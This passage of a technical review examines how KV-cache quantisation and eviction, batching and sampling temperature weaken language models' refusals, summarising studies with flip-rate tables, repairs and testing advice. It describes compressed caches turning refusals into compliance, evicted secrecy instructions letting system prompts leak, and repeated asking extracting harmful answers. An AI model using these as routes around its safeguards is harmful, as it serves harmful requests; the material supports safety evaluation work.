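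Quantising the cache works much like quantising weights, except that the software has to round each key and value as it arrives. At 4 bits, the conversation's 1 GB cache shrinks to about 0.26 GB plus the scales. A layer can use one scale for everything, one per token, or one per channel, where a channel is one position in the key or value vector.

The other approach, called eviction, drops whole tokens from the cache, so later tokens can no longer attend to them. StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones. According to *Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction* (2026), H2O keeps recent tokens and those that receive the most attention, while SnapKV uses a short stretch of text to predict which parts of the prompt the model will still need.

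### Eleven models with a rounded cache

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights on 1,894 prompts. These included 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, 320 from HarmBench, and 450 XSTest prompts, of which 250 were harmless but sounded harmful. Another 541 prompts tested whether the models followed instructions, and the researchers wrote the remaining 63. In the main experiments, they quantized the cache with one scale per token and always used the most likely next token. The WildGuard classifier judged whether each reply was a refusal, and it agreed with human labels on 94% of 200 replies.

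Their main measure, ConditionalFlip, is the share of original refusals that become compliance:

(requests refused at 16 bits and answered at b bits) / (requests refused at 16 bits).

The table shows this share for AdvBench.

| Refusals lost | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.7% | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3.2% | 10.6% | 11.4% | 93.1% |
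| Yi-1.5-9B | 1.3% | 5.4% | 20.1% | 83.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.6% | 4.8% | 43.7% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.0% | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.4% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 50.0% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that no low bit width is safe for every model. They report that the collapse starts at 6 bits for Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 bits for Mistral-7B, and 2 bits for Llama and Gemma. The larger models mostly tolerated 3 bits, but none tolerated 2. Small differences in the table mean little, since elsewhere the study gives three different values for Mistral-Small's loss at 2 bits (41.6%, 46.2% and 47.1%).

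Xu and colleagues put up to 8,192 tokens of encyclopedic text before the harmful requests, and the losses at 4 bits showed no consistent trend as the text got longer in either of the two models they tried.

### How silent are the losses?

The study mainly claims that compressing the cache can "silently" destroy refusals, meaning that perplexity does not reveal the loss. In its main example, Mistral-7B refused 328 of 520 harmful requests before compression. At 4 bits, 50 of those refusals (15.2%) became answers, while perplexity rose by only 3%. But the study's measure, ConditionalFlip, counts only changes from refusal to answer. About 44 requests that Mistral had answered before became refusals, so it still refused 322. Many individual decisions changed, as they did in Kaya's 8-bit builds, but the total number of harmful requests that Mistral answered barely rose.

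| Model and cache | Refusals lost | Refusal rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 15.2% | 63.1% → 61.9% | 5.2 → 5.4 |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 3 bits | 20.1% | 91.9% → 74.6% | 5.3 → 6.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3 bits | 43.7% | 96.9% → 55.8% | 5.5 → 27.4 |
| DeepSeek-7B, 3 bits | 51.6% | 93.8% → 47.7% | 6.9 → 62.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 bits | 90.3% | 99.0% → 10.0% | 6.5 → 44,985 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3 bits | 1.7% | 93.1% → 96.3% | 6.4 → 31.0 |

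Yi-1.5-9B is a better example of a drop in refusals that could go unnoticed. Its refusal rate fell by 17 percentage points while its perplexity rose by 26%, an increase that an operator might accept for a much smaller cache. The model also still seemed to work normally, since it refused only 2.0% of the harmless XSTest prompts, the same as before.

The largest losses came with damage that anyone who measured perplexity or read a few replies would have noticed. Every loss above 40% on AdvBench came with a perplexity at least about five times the original. At 6 bits, Qwen-2.5-7B's perplexity had already reached 1,803, and its pass rate on the instruction-following test had fallen from 69.5% to 16.8%. At 4 bits, WildGuard labelled 97.2% of its replies to harmless XSTest prompts as refusals, up from 4.8%. A model that appears to refuse nearly all harmless prompts and answer nearly all harmful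 ones is probably writing text that the judge can't classify properly.

Garbled replies can also hide a loss of refusals. Llama-3.1-8B seemed to refuse slightly more with its keys and values rounded to 3 bits, but when Xu and colleagues rounded only the keys, it lost 18 refusals instead of 8. They examined 16 requests that the model answered with only the keys rounded but apparently refused with both rounded. With only the keys rounded, the replies were fluent and averaged 1,137 characters. With both rounded, they were garbled and averaged 76 characters, and WildGuard had counted them as refusals.

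### An 8-bit cache in vLLM

Xu and colleagues also ran Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM on 100 AdvBench requests, using two 8-bit floating-point (FP8) formats. The e4m3 format, the one usually used for weights, has three bits for the digits, so it can represent eight values from 1 up to but not including 2, spaced 0.125 apart. The e5m2 format covers a wider range but has only two bits for the digits, so it can represent only four values in that interval, spaced 0.25 apart.

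With a 16-bit cache, the model refused 99 of the 100 requests. It stopped refusing 7 of those with e4m3 (7.1%, 95% confidence interval 3.5% to 13.9%) and 30 with e5m2 (30.3%, interval 22.1% to 40.0%). The overall refusal rate fell to 93% and 69%, so new refusals offset little of the loss. In the simulated tests, the same model lost only 0.2% of its refusals with evenly spaced 8-bit levels.

This is the study's most practical warning, because operators can simply switch on the e5m2 setting. However, it comes from the most fragile of the eleven models, and Xu and colleagues give no perplexity for these runs, so it is unclear whether a quality check would have caught the problem. In a conference summary, Xu and colleagues call cache quantisation "a production default" in vLLM and two other serving programs, but in their own vLLM test the automatic setting kept the cache at 16 bits.

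### Speculative decoding gives little warning

Many servers use speculative decoding to generate text faster. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single run, which takes less time than generating them one by one. The server keeps the tokens that the large model accepts and discards the rest. Operators track the acceptance rate, the share of proposed tokens that are accepted, because a higher rate means faster replies.

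Xu and colleagues used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights to draft text for Qwen-2.5-7B and rounded only the larger model's cache.

| Cache of the larger model | AdvBench refusals | Acceptance rate | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 87.5% | 38.8% | 25.3 |
| 8 bits | 85.0% | 38.6% | 20.6 |
| 4 bits | 0.0% | 23.5% | 17.0 |
| 3 bits | 0.0% | 43.4% | 24.2 |

They conclude that the acceptance rate gave no warning. That is true at 3 bits, where the rate was higher than with the original cache even though all refusals had disappeared. At 4 bits, however, acceptance fell by two fifths and speed by a third, and an operator who knew the normal values might well investigate drops that large. The acceptance rate measures only how well two models agree, so it can't show whether the text they agree on is safe or even sensible.

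### Outliers and the channels that carry refusal

Xu and colleagues attribute the differences between models to which channels carry information about refusal. Suppose a layer's keys have one outlier channel, with values from −7 to 7, and another channel that carries information about refusal, with values from −0.5 to 0.5. At 3 bits with one shared scale, the software rounds values to seven levels about 2.3 apart. Every value in the second channel rounds to zero and its information is lost, as happened to the small weights grouped with an outlier in the earlier example. If the second channel had its own scale, its levels would be about 0.17 apart and most of the information would survive.

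They also derive how much separate scales should help. With many levels, the average squared rounding error is the square of the step between levels divided by 12, and the step is proportional to the range that the scale has to cover. Separate scales therefore reduce the error in the refusal channels by

1 − (average of R_c²) / R²,

where R_c is the range of each refusal channel and R is the largest range in the layer. In the example, the ranges are 1 and 14, and the reduction is 99.5%. If the refusal channel had a range of 12, it would be only 27%, because the shared scale would already suit it fairly well. The formula assumes that rounding errors are spread evenly between levels, which is not the case when a whole channel rounds to zero.

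Some of the evidence supports this account. Rounding the first layer of Qwen-2.5-7B's cache to 3 bits with a shared scale removed 82.9% of the AdvBench refusals, and using separate scales reduced the loss to 21.4%. Rounding the keys does the most harm to refusals, because keys determine which earlier tokens the model attends to. At 4 bits, rounding only the keys removed 92.2% of Qwen's refusals, while rounding only the values removed 0.6%. All 465 Qwen replies that changed from refusal to compliance differed from the original at the first token, compared with 8% of such replies in Mistral-7B.

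The claim that refusal is especially vulnerable has weaker support. Xu and colleagues state that the features behind refusal are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding than the model's activations as a whole. They derived this figure by assuming that those features carry between a thousandth and a hundredth of the average signal strength, a range they chose to fit the results. They did measure the rounding error along the refusal direction, and it was 8.2 times as large in Qwen's most sensitive layer as in Mistral's. But the total error was also 4.5 times as large, so much of the difference arises because Qwen's cache is harder to round accurately in general.

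### Finding and protecting the sensitive layers

Xu and colleagues turned this account into a test that takes about 35 minutes on one GPU. It rounds the cache of one layer at a time to find the layer where rounding removes the most refusals, and counts how many other layers are sensitive. In the most sensitive layer, it then compares a shared scale with separate scales for each channel. The result is the Per-Channel Reduction:

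PCR = 1 − (refusals lost with separate scales) / (refusals lost with a shared scale).

In Mistral-7B's most sensitive layer, the two losses were 7.9% and 34.2%, which gives a PCR of 77%.

Smaller groups will probably help if the PCR is high, so the test's recommended setting is then one scale for every 64 channels. If the PCR is low, the sensitive layers should stay at 16 bits, because smaller groups probably won't help. A model with many sensitive layers may need both changes. The next table shows the results on AdvBench, where recovery is the fraction of the loss that the repair removed.

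| Model | PCR | Repair | Bits | Refusals lost, before → after | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.5% | First two layers at 16 bits | 4 | 90.3% → 1.9% | 97.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | Groups of 64 | 2 | 91.8% → 2.7% | 97.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 75.0% | Groups of 64 | 2 | 46.2% → 2.5% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 87.5% | Groups of 64 | 3 | 51.6% → 7.6% | 85.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 55.6% | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 3 | 43.8% → 6.9% | 84.2% |
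| Yi-1.5-9B | 50.0% | Groups of 64 | 3 | 19.9% → 5.4% | 72.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 88.9% | Groups of 64 | 4 | 10.2% → 4.2% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 76.9% | Groups of 64 | 4 | 15.2% → 7.3% | 52.0% |

Most of these repairs add little memory. Groups of 64 add about 3% to the compressed cache, and Qwen's two protected layers add 7% by the researchers' count. Phi-3.5-mini needs 47% more memory, which gives up much of the saving. Protecting more layers can also make a model lose more refusals. Qwen lost 0.6% of its refusals with its first three layers at 16 bits but 5.8% with the first four, so an operator has to test each combination.

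The evidence is stronger for the repairs than for the PCR score, which is meant for choosing between them. Xu and colleagues set the score's thresholds using the same models they studied, and none scored below 30%, the range in which smaller groups are supposed to be useless. Qwen scored 54.5% on the researchers' own prompts but 74.2% on AdvBench. By the AdvBench score, groups of 64 should be enough for Qwen, but they recovered only 2.4% of its loss. The search for sensitive layers was more reliable and identified Qwen's first layer on both sets of prompts. The whole procedure also worked on OLMo-2-7B, which the researchers had kept out of the main study. Groups of 64 cut that model's loss from 64.3% to 1.8%.

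An operator may not need the diagnosis if the server already uses a better rounding method. KIVI, an existing method, gives each channel of the keys its own scale and uses groups of 32 for the values. At 4 bits, it reduced Qwen's loss from 90.3% to 13.8%, and at 2 bits it reduced Llama's from 58.1% to 17.6%. It did not increase the loss in any of the eight models Xu and colleagues tried.

A system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests can help preserve refusals. With a 4-bit cache, it reduced Mistral-7B's loss of refusals from 15.2% to 0.6%, although Qwen still lost 79.9%. But the model stores the system prompt in the same cache, so a server that drops cache entries can delete part of the prompt.

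### Dropping entries can delete an instruction

Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, tested what happens when a server drops some of a system prompt's entries from the key-value cache. They used StreamingLLM, H2O, SnapKV and two other eviction methods on Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. Each system prompt began with an instruction not to reveal its contents, followed by an instruction about how to answer, such as which language to use. They then either gave the model an ordinary request or asked it to reveal its instructions.

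The models usually kept following the second instruction even when most of the cache was gone, but they soon began to ignore the first, the secrecy instruction, and reveal the prompt. The leaks became less complete only at very high compression, when too little of the prompt remained for the model to repeat. Testing the models on ordinary requests would therefore have shown few problems even when they were ignoring the secrecy instruction.

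The main cause was that the methods dropped entries from the two instructions unevenly. StreamingLLM and SnapKV, which leaked the most, kept a large share of the second instruction and much less of the first. When Chen and colleagues put the secrecy instruction last, the models protected the prompt better but quickly got worse at following the other instruction. K-Norm came closest to treating both instructions equally, but it often dropped the wrong words and still leaked. The researchers propose marking important words that the software must keep and making it drop a similar share of each instruction. They report that both changes reduced the problem.

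These experiments measured leaked prompts, not answers to harmful requests. An instruction to refuse certain requests could disappear in the same way, but refusals learned in safety training are stored in the weights, which eviction doesn't change. But *AnchorKV* (2026), which proposes an eviction method designed to preserve refusals, supports the broader concern that compressing the cache can weaken safety while accuracy holds up.

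Eviction can also help defend against jailbreaks. *AnchorKV* describes an earlier defence, RobustKV, which relies on the observation that a successful jailbreak draws the model's attention to its misleading framing and away from the harmful request inside it. Dropping the tokens that receive the least attention therefore tends to remove the request. RobustKV was designed as a defence rather than to save memory, so it is unclear whether this would still work on a server that drops most of its cache.

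## Does batching change refusals?

Batching means processing several requests together on the same hardware. It can change a model's reply even if the weights and key-value cache stay at 16 bits, because batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Batching seems to change refusals only rarely. In tests on three small models, about 0.16% of results showed a real change after a reviewer removed scoring errors.

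### Why servers process requests together

When a GPU generates text for one user, it spends most of its time reading the model's weights from memory, once for every token. If eight users are waiting for their next token, one read can serve all eight. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured 845 tokens per second on a server with 10 active requests and 931 with 11. Each user still received about 85 tokens per second, so the extra request barely slowed the others.

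Requests arrive at different times, and their replies differ in length. Suppose a server can process two requests at a time and receives three, A, B and C, whose replies are 2, 6 and 3 tokens long. Each step produces one token for every request in the batch.

| Step | Static batching | Continuous batching |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A and B | A and B |
| 3–5 | B, one place unused | B and C |
| 6 | B, one place unused | B, one place unused |
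| 7–9 | C, one place unused | Finished |

Static batching keeps A and B together until the longer reply ends, so C has to wait until step 7. With continuous batching, the server updates the batch after every token. A leaves after step 2, C takes its place, and all three replies are ready after 6 steps instead of 9. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls this iteration-level scheduling and credits it to Orca, an earlier serving system.

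The key-value cache limits how many requests fit in a batch. Earlier systems reserved one continuous block of memory for each request, large enough for the longest text allowed. If the limit were 2,048 tokens, the system would reserve space for all 2,048 even for a request with a 5-token prompt and a 6-token reply. Kwon and colleagues found that only 20% to 38% of the cache memory in such systems held real data.

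Kwon and colleagues' own system, vLLM, divides the cache into small blocks and assigns them as the text grows. With blocks of four tokens and prompts of five, request A needs two blocks, B needs three and C needs two. When A finishes, C can use A's blocks. The blocks don't have to be next to each other, because a table records where each one is. Kwon and colleagues report that vLLM produced 2 to 4 times as much text as Orca and another system, with the same delay for users.

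Paging changes where the server stores the cache but not the numbers in it. However, it allows larger batches, and with continuous batching, the batch can change in the middle of a reply. For example, request B might run alongside A, then C, and finally alone.

### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same reply

The temperature setting controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same request should always get the same reply. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested this by asking Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The model gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies had the same first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

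Batching can change a model's output because of rounding. Most models run in 16-bit formats such as BF16, whose values just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. A sum that falls between two of these values has to round to one of them, so the order of the additions, which can vary with batch size, can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. Adding the two small numbers first gives a total of about 1.0078, while starting with 1.0 gives 1.0 because each small number is rounded away.

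| Order of addition | After the first addition | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0016 + 0.0027, then + 1.0 | about 0.0043 | 1.0078 |
| 0.0016 + 1.0, then + 0.0027 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Adding the two small numbers together first makes a sum just large enough to round the total up, but if they are added to 1.0 one at a time, each is lost to rounding.

Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of thousands of products. The GPU program that does the multiplication, called a kernel, divides the work among many cores. A large batch has enough sums for each core to compute whole ones. With a small batch, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the kernel often splits each sum into parts, computes them on different cores and adds the partial results. This is faster, but it changes the order of the additions. Attention kernels split their work similarly when the key-value cache is long.

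Thinking Machines Lab argues that a language model's results vary between identical requests because the batch size changes, not because GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order, as is commonly thought. The lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. A server given exactly the same set of requests would also repeat its replies exactly. But the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which no single user can control or see. In an ordinary model, other users' requests affect a reply only through the number and length of the texts in the batch, not through their wording.

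### How a near-tie becomes a refusal or an answer

Rounding differences this small can change the chosen token only when two tokens are almost equally likely. Yuan and colleagues show a case in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. When they ran the same question with a different set-up, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The gap in the first run corresponds to a difference of 0.125 between the two tokens' raw scores. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart, so the two runs may have differed by a single rounding step.

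The same thing could happen at the start of a reply to a harmful request, where the two most likely first tokens might be "I", which begins a refusal, and "Sure", which begins an answer.

| How the server runs the request | Score for "I" | Score for "Sure" | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 20.125 | 20.0 | Refusal |
| In a batch of eight | 20.0 | 20.125 | Answer |

Each score has moved by one step. If no other token were likely, the probability of "I" would fall only from 53% to 47%, but at temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, so the first token changes. The rest of the reply then follows from this token, since chat models rarely switch to a refusal once they have begun to answer.

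Most differences from batching probably come too late in the reply to matter for refusals. Gond and colleagues ran 350 ordinary requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first one at a time and then in changing batches. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and almost none matched after it. A chat model has usually refused or started to answer before that first difference appears.

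Reasoning models have more chances to diverge because they write more before answering. Yuan and colleagues ran models on the AIME'24 maths contest with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A difference of 9.2 points is fewer than three of the contest's 30 problems. The variation disappeared when the researchers used 32-bit numbers throughout. Refusals may vary less than maths answers, since Ri and colleagues found that reasoning models mostly settle whether to refuse near the start of their thinking.

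### Batch-invariant kernels and what they cost

A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers in each sum in the same order for every batch size. For matrix multiplication, the easiest way to do this is to always divide the work the same way. For attention, the kernel divides the cache into parts of a fixed size. A cache of 1,000 tokens always splits into three parts of 256 tokens and one of 232, whereas an ordinary kernel might use four parts of 250 or some other number, depending on how many cores are free. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

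Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't use the fastest method for each batch size. Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 short replies with Qwen3-8B in 26 seconds using ordinary vLLM, and in 42 seconds using its batch-invariant version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller slowdown for SGLang, another serving program, whose runs took 34% longer on average with two of its attention kernels. Gond and colleagues measured a much larger slowdown when only one of 11 requests needed a repeatable reply. The whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell from 931 to about 415 tokens per second.

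LMSYS recommends this mode mainly for debugging and reproducible research, and vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta. Some newer systems try to get repeatable replies from ordinary kernels. The system by Gond and colleagues generates text as usual, then recalculates recent tokens in groups of a fixed size and goes back if any differ. It never had to go back for more than half of the requests, and the server can skip the check for users who don't need it. *CoRun* (2026) describes a simpler approach, which pads every batch to the maximum size so that the kernels always process the same number of requests. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) describes a method for kernels written by language models that accepts only batch-invariant ones.

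Batch-invariant kernels make a model's replies more consistent but don't make the model safer. They fix the order in which numbers are added, and if "Sure" scores higher than the start of a refusal under that order, the model answers the harmful request every time. They do help with safety testing, because a test at temperature zero should produce the same reply that users get, provided the model, software and hardware are also the same.

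Mixture-of-experts models can depend on the batch in another way. These models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. *DiFR* (2025) explains that if each expert can handle only a limited number of tokens, the experts that process one user's text can depend on what other users have sent. The content of the other requests could then matter as well as their number. This doesn't have to happen in every such model, since vLLM lists several mixture-of-experts models among those it has tested for batch invariance.

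### Four studies of refusals under batching

In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) ran the same prompts under different batching conditions, always at temperature zero. The safety prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks and questions that test for social bias. Other prompts tested knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, to show whether batching affected safety more than it affected replies in general.

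The first study tested three models with 1 to 3 billion weights at batch sizes from 1 to 32 and scored 31,410 results. The label changed for 0.51% of the safety results and 0.14% of the others, which suggested that batching was especially harmful to safety. One reviewer then read 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were real. In most of the rest, the automatic scoring was wrong, for example because it treated a reworded refusal as a different decision. This correction lowered the estimated rate to about 0.16%.

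The corrected rate is close to the 0.14% for the other prompts, so the scoring may have caused much of the apparent difference. Refusals are harder to score than multiple-choice answers because they can be worded in many ways.

Requests that arrive at the same time may still end up in different batches, so Kadadekar also submitted some prompts together as a list to ensure the software processed them in one batch. The rate of safety flips was 0.80%, and the results agreed with those of the earlier method 99.4% of the time. Batching itself therefore seems to cause label changes, although this 0.80% has not had the same manual correction.

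The apparent bias against safety disappeared in the second study, which covered 15 models and 127,224 records. Safety labels flipped 0.94 times as often as other labels. These flips also tended to go in the safer direction, with 159 from compliance to refusal and 81 the other way. Safety flip rates ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models. A model's rate correlated strongly with how often its text changed (0.91), but its type of safety training didn't predict the rate.

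That correlation is partly built in, since a reply's label can't change unless its text does. Comparing texts could still help find models that need closer testing, because it requires no judge. The flip rates are probably too high, because nearly three quarters of the flips reviewed in the first study were errors, and the second study relied on automatic pattern matching.

The third study tested whether the mix of requests in a batch matters. Kadadekar kept the batch size at eight, varied the other requests and collected 14,250 records. Kadadekar detected no overall effect, but the study could reliably detect only changes of at least 4.7 percentage points. That is almost 30 times the corrected flip rate from the first study, so an effect as small as that rate would have gone unnoticed. Kadadekar was also able to confirm batch sharing in only 22.1% of cases.

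Of the 31 flips with a clear direction, 28 were towards less safe replies (90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 75% to 97%). There is little reason to expect this imbalance from how batching works, because in an ordinary model the wording of the other requests doesn't affect the calculation. A few prompts that were already near a tie between a safe and an unsafe reply could have produced most of the unsafe flips, especially if the same prompts flipped under several conditions. The second study had far more flips, and those were more often towards safer replies.

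The fourth study provides the best evidence about the cause. Kadadekar reran 55 cases whose labels had seemed to flip in the first study, using one H100 GPU, with and without batch-invariant kernels.

| Kernels | Cases | Label flips | Text changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vLLM | 55 | 22 | 25 |
| Batch-invariant vLLM | 55 | 0 | 0 |

Nothing else changed between the two runs, so the flips that reappeared must have depended on the ordinary kernels. Kadadekar chose these 55 cases because they had flipped before, so the 22 that flipped again can't be used to estimate how often refusals flip in general. Only 15 of the 22 flipped in the same direction as before, as one might expect if the two options are nearly tied.

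These studies include almost no tests of large models or of models spread across several GPUs, and the 0.16% figure depends on a single reviewer's judgement. Even so, batching seems to affect refusals much less than weight quantisation, which removed more than half of the refusals in some 4-bit builds.

### Batching compared with ordinary randomness

Few services run at temperature zero, and random sampling changes refusals far more often than batching seems to. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of several temperatures. A judge labelled every reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The table shows the share of prompts that received more than one label across the five runs.

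| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Larsen kept the batch-size setting at 32 throughout, so the figures at temperature zero don't measure the effect of batching. They also aren't comparable with Kadadekar's rates, because five runs and three possible labels give each prompt's label more chances to change, and some of the changes came from the judge. For Qwen2.5-7B, the judge gave different labels to identical replies on at least 9 of the 81 prompts whose labels changed at temperature zero.

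Someone who wants a harmful answer can exploit this randomness by asking again. Larsen looked at cases in which a model fully complied at least once in 20 runs across all temperatures. In half of these, the expected number of attempts before the first compliant reply was two or fewer. At temperature zero, asking again could produce a different reply if the server's load had changed, but only for requests that were close to a tie.

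## Do the changes add up, and how should the served model be tested?

A public chat model may be fine-tuned, rounded to 4 bits and running on a busy server at a temperature of 0.7. Most experiments change one of these things at a time. The few that combine them have not found that the changes generally amplify each other, but most of those used harmful training data or measured something other than refusals. To know how a particular combination behaves, an operator therefore has to test it.

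### Quantisation and temperature

To find out whether two changes amplify each other, researchers test each one separately and then both together. Suppose a model answers 10% of harmful requests originally, 14% after quantisation and 13% at a higher temperature. If the effects add up, the quantised model at the higher temperature will answer 17%. A result of 22% would mean they amplify each other, and 15% would mean they partly overlap.

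*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) reports this kind of experiment on nine chat models from six families. Each model ran at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ, using six temperatures from 0 to 1. A panel of six models judged about 322,000 replies, or 2,000 for each combination of model, precision and temperature.

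Quantisation by itself did little harm. At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. Safety worsened most clearly in SmolLM3-3B, already the least safe model, where the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Temperature changed the average rate only modestly but made individual decisions much less stable. In the vulnerable models, the measure of how often decisions flipped reached 53.0% at temperature 1.

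4-bit rounding and a higher temperature mostly did not amplify each other. Prasad and Pal's index of the combined effect ranged from −0.195 to +0.045. It was mostly negative, meaning that the two changes together did less damage than the sum of their separate effects. But 4-bit rounding alone had damaged few of these models, so a higher temperature had little damage to amplify. The experiment also changed the rounding method along with the bit width, and it included no 4-bit GPTQ builds, the type that failed most often in Kadadekar's audit.

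*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) found a similar pattern in accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy collapsed between temperatures of 0.7 and 1.3 at every level of quantisation, while none of the robust models lost more than 12 points at any level. In fine-tuned models, the effect of temperature on safety seems to depend on the model. Fraser and colleagues found that their tuned Llama models were always more harmful on average at 0.7 than at 0, but saw no clear difference in the Mistral models.

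### Fine-tuning and quantisation

There is very little evidence about refusals in models that are both fine-tuned and quantised. Kumar and colleagues' early study *Fine-Tuning, Quantization, and LLMs* (2024) found that fine-tuning generally made jailbreaks more successful and that the effect of quantisation varied. It tested much older models, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

Two more recent experiments fine-tuned models that were already quantised. In a two-page student paper, *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, Le (2026) trained LoRA adapters for Llama-2-7B-Chat and a GPTQ version of it on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. Afterwards, the attack success rate was 89.4% for the 16-bit model and 83.7% for the quantised one. Safe LoRA reduced it to 0.2% in both.

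*Q-resafe* reports tests of QLoRA at 4 and 8 bits with 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. The 4-bit versions always had a higher attack success rate than the 8-bit versions, but by less than 4 percentage points. Harmful training data had such a large effect in both experiments that a smaller effect of rounding would have been hard to see.

Fraser and colleagues' experiment with the models' own answers is more relevant to ordinary users because it combined quantisation with LoRA. Training on those answers did much less damage, so most of the harm in QLoRA probably comes from new training data, and less from the rounded weights.

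People also often fine-tune a model at 16 bits on harmless data and then round its weights. The closest evidence on this order comes from medical exams, which don't measure refusals. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) tested three medical models and two general ones after 4-bit GPTQ. The medical model BioMistral-7B's score fell by 19.7% on one exam but rose by 0.8% on another. Meditron-7B, also a medical model, lost nothing on either, while the general model Llama-3.1-8B lost 11.2% and 0.4%. The medical models therefore didn't consistently lose more than the general ones.

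Quantising a model after fine-tuning it could still cause harm that neither step would cause alone. Fine-tuning might leave the model refusing a request by a much smaller margin, and rounding could then reverse the refusal. A test between the two steps would still show a refusal, and the same rounding would have done little to the original model. None of these experiments tested this possibility. Quantising a fine-tuned model doesn't have to make it less safe, however, and *Q-realign* proposes using the quantisation step to restore refusals.

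### Why flip rates from separate tests can't be added

Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured the effect of combining changes on two Cloudflare models that choose an answer from a fixed list, using the same 2,400 questions throughout. In the 9-billion-weight model, switching from one serving program to another flipped 8 choices, and rounding to FP8 within the second program flipped 51. Making both changes flipped 47, fewer than the sum of 59. In the 27-billion-weight model, the separate changes flipped 13 and 39 choices, and both together flipped 33.

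When a provider makes two changes to a model, the second can undo a flip that the first caused, or flip an answer that the first had brought close to a tie. A provider therefore can't estimate its service's flip rate by adding up published rates for quantisation, cache compression and batching. Chimeraforge's self-published *Conclusive Report 134-137* adds its estimates for quantisation and simultaneous requests in this way, but acknowledges that nobody had checked whether the two effects were independent.

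### Testing the exact served stack

An operator may want to know how often users can get a harmful answer, or whether a particular change made the model less safe. To measure how often users can get a harmful answer, the operator has to test the model exactly as it is served, with the same weight file, adapter, cache format, software version, hardware, system prompt, temperature and filters. The test should also send requests at a realistic rate, because the server's load affects how requests are batched.

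Some of these settings are easy to miss. Blagojevich and Sunderland found that a version of transformers, a popular software library, selected one of three GPU programs depending on which other packages were installed, without reporting which. Switching between two of these programs flipped 10 of the 2,400 choices in one model and 14 in the other.

To measure the effect of one change, the operator should run the original and the modified model on the same server software. Comparing a 4-bit file in llama.cpp with a 16-bit model in vLLM would mix the effect of rounding with the effect of different software. If the complete stack does badly, the operator can undo one change at a time to find the cause.

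If a service samples its replies, testing it also requires several samples per prompt. Larsen found that 18% to 28% of harmful prompts, depending on the model, changed label across 20 combinations of seed and temperature. If each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a harmful answer, a user who asks ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one. A test with one reply per prompt can estimate the average rate of harmful answers, but not which prompts give different results on different attempts.

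### The same prompts before and after

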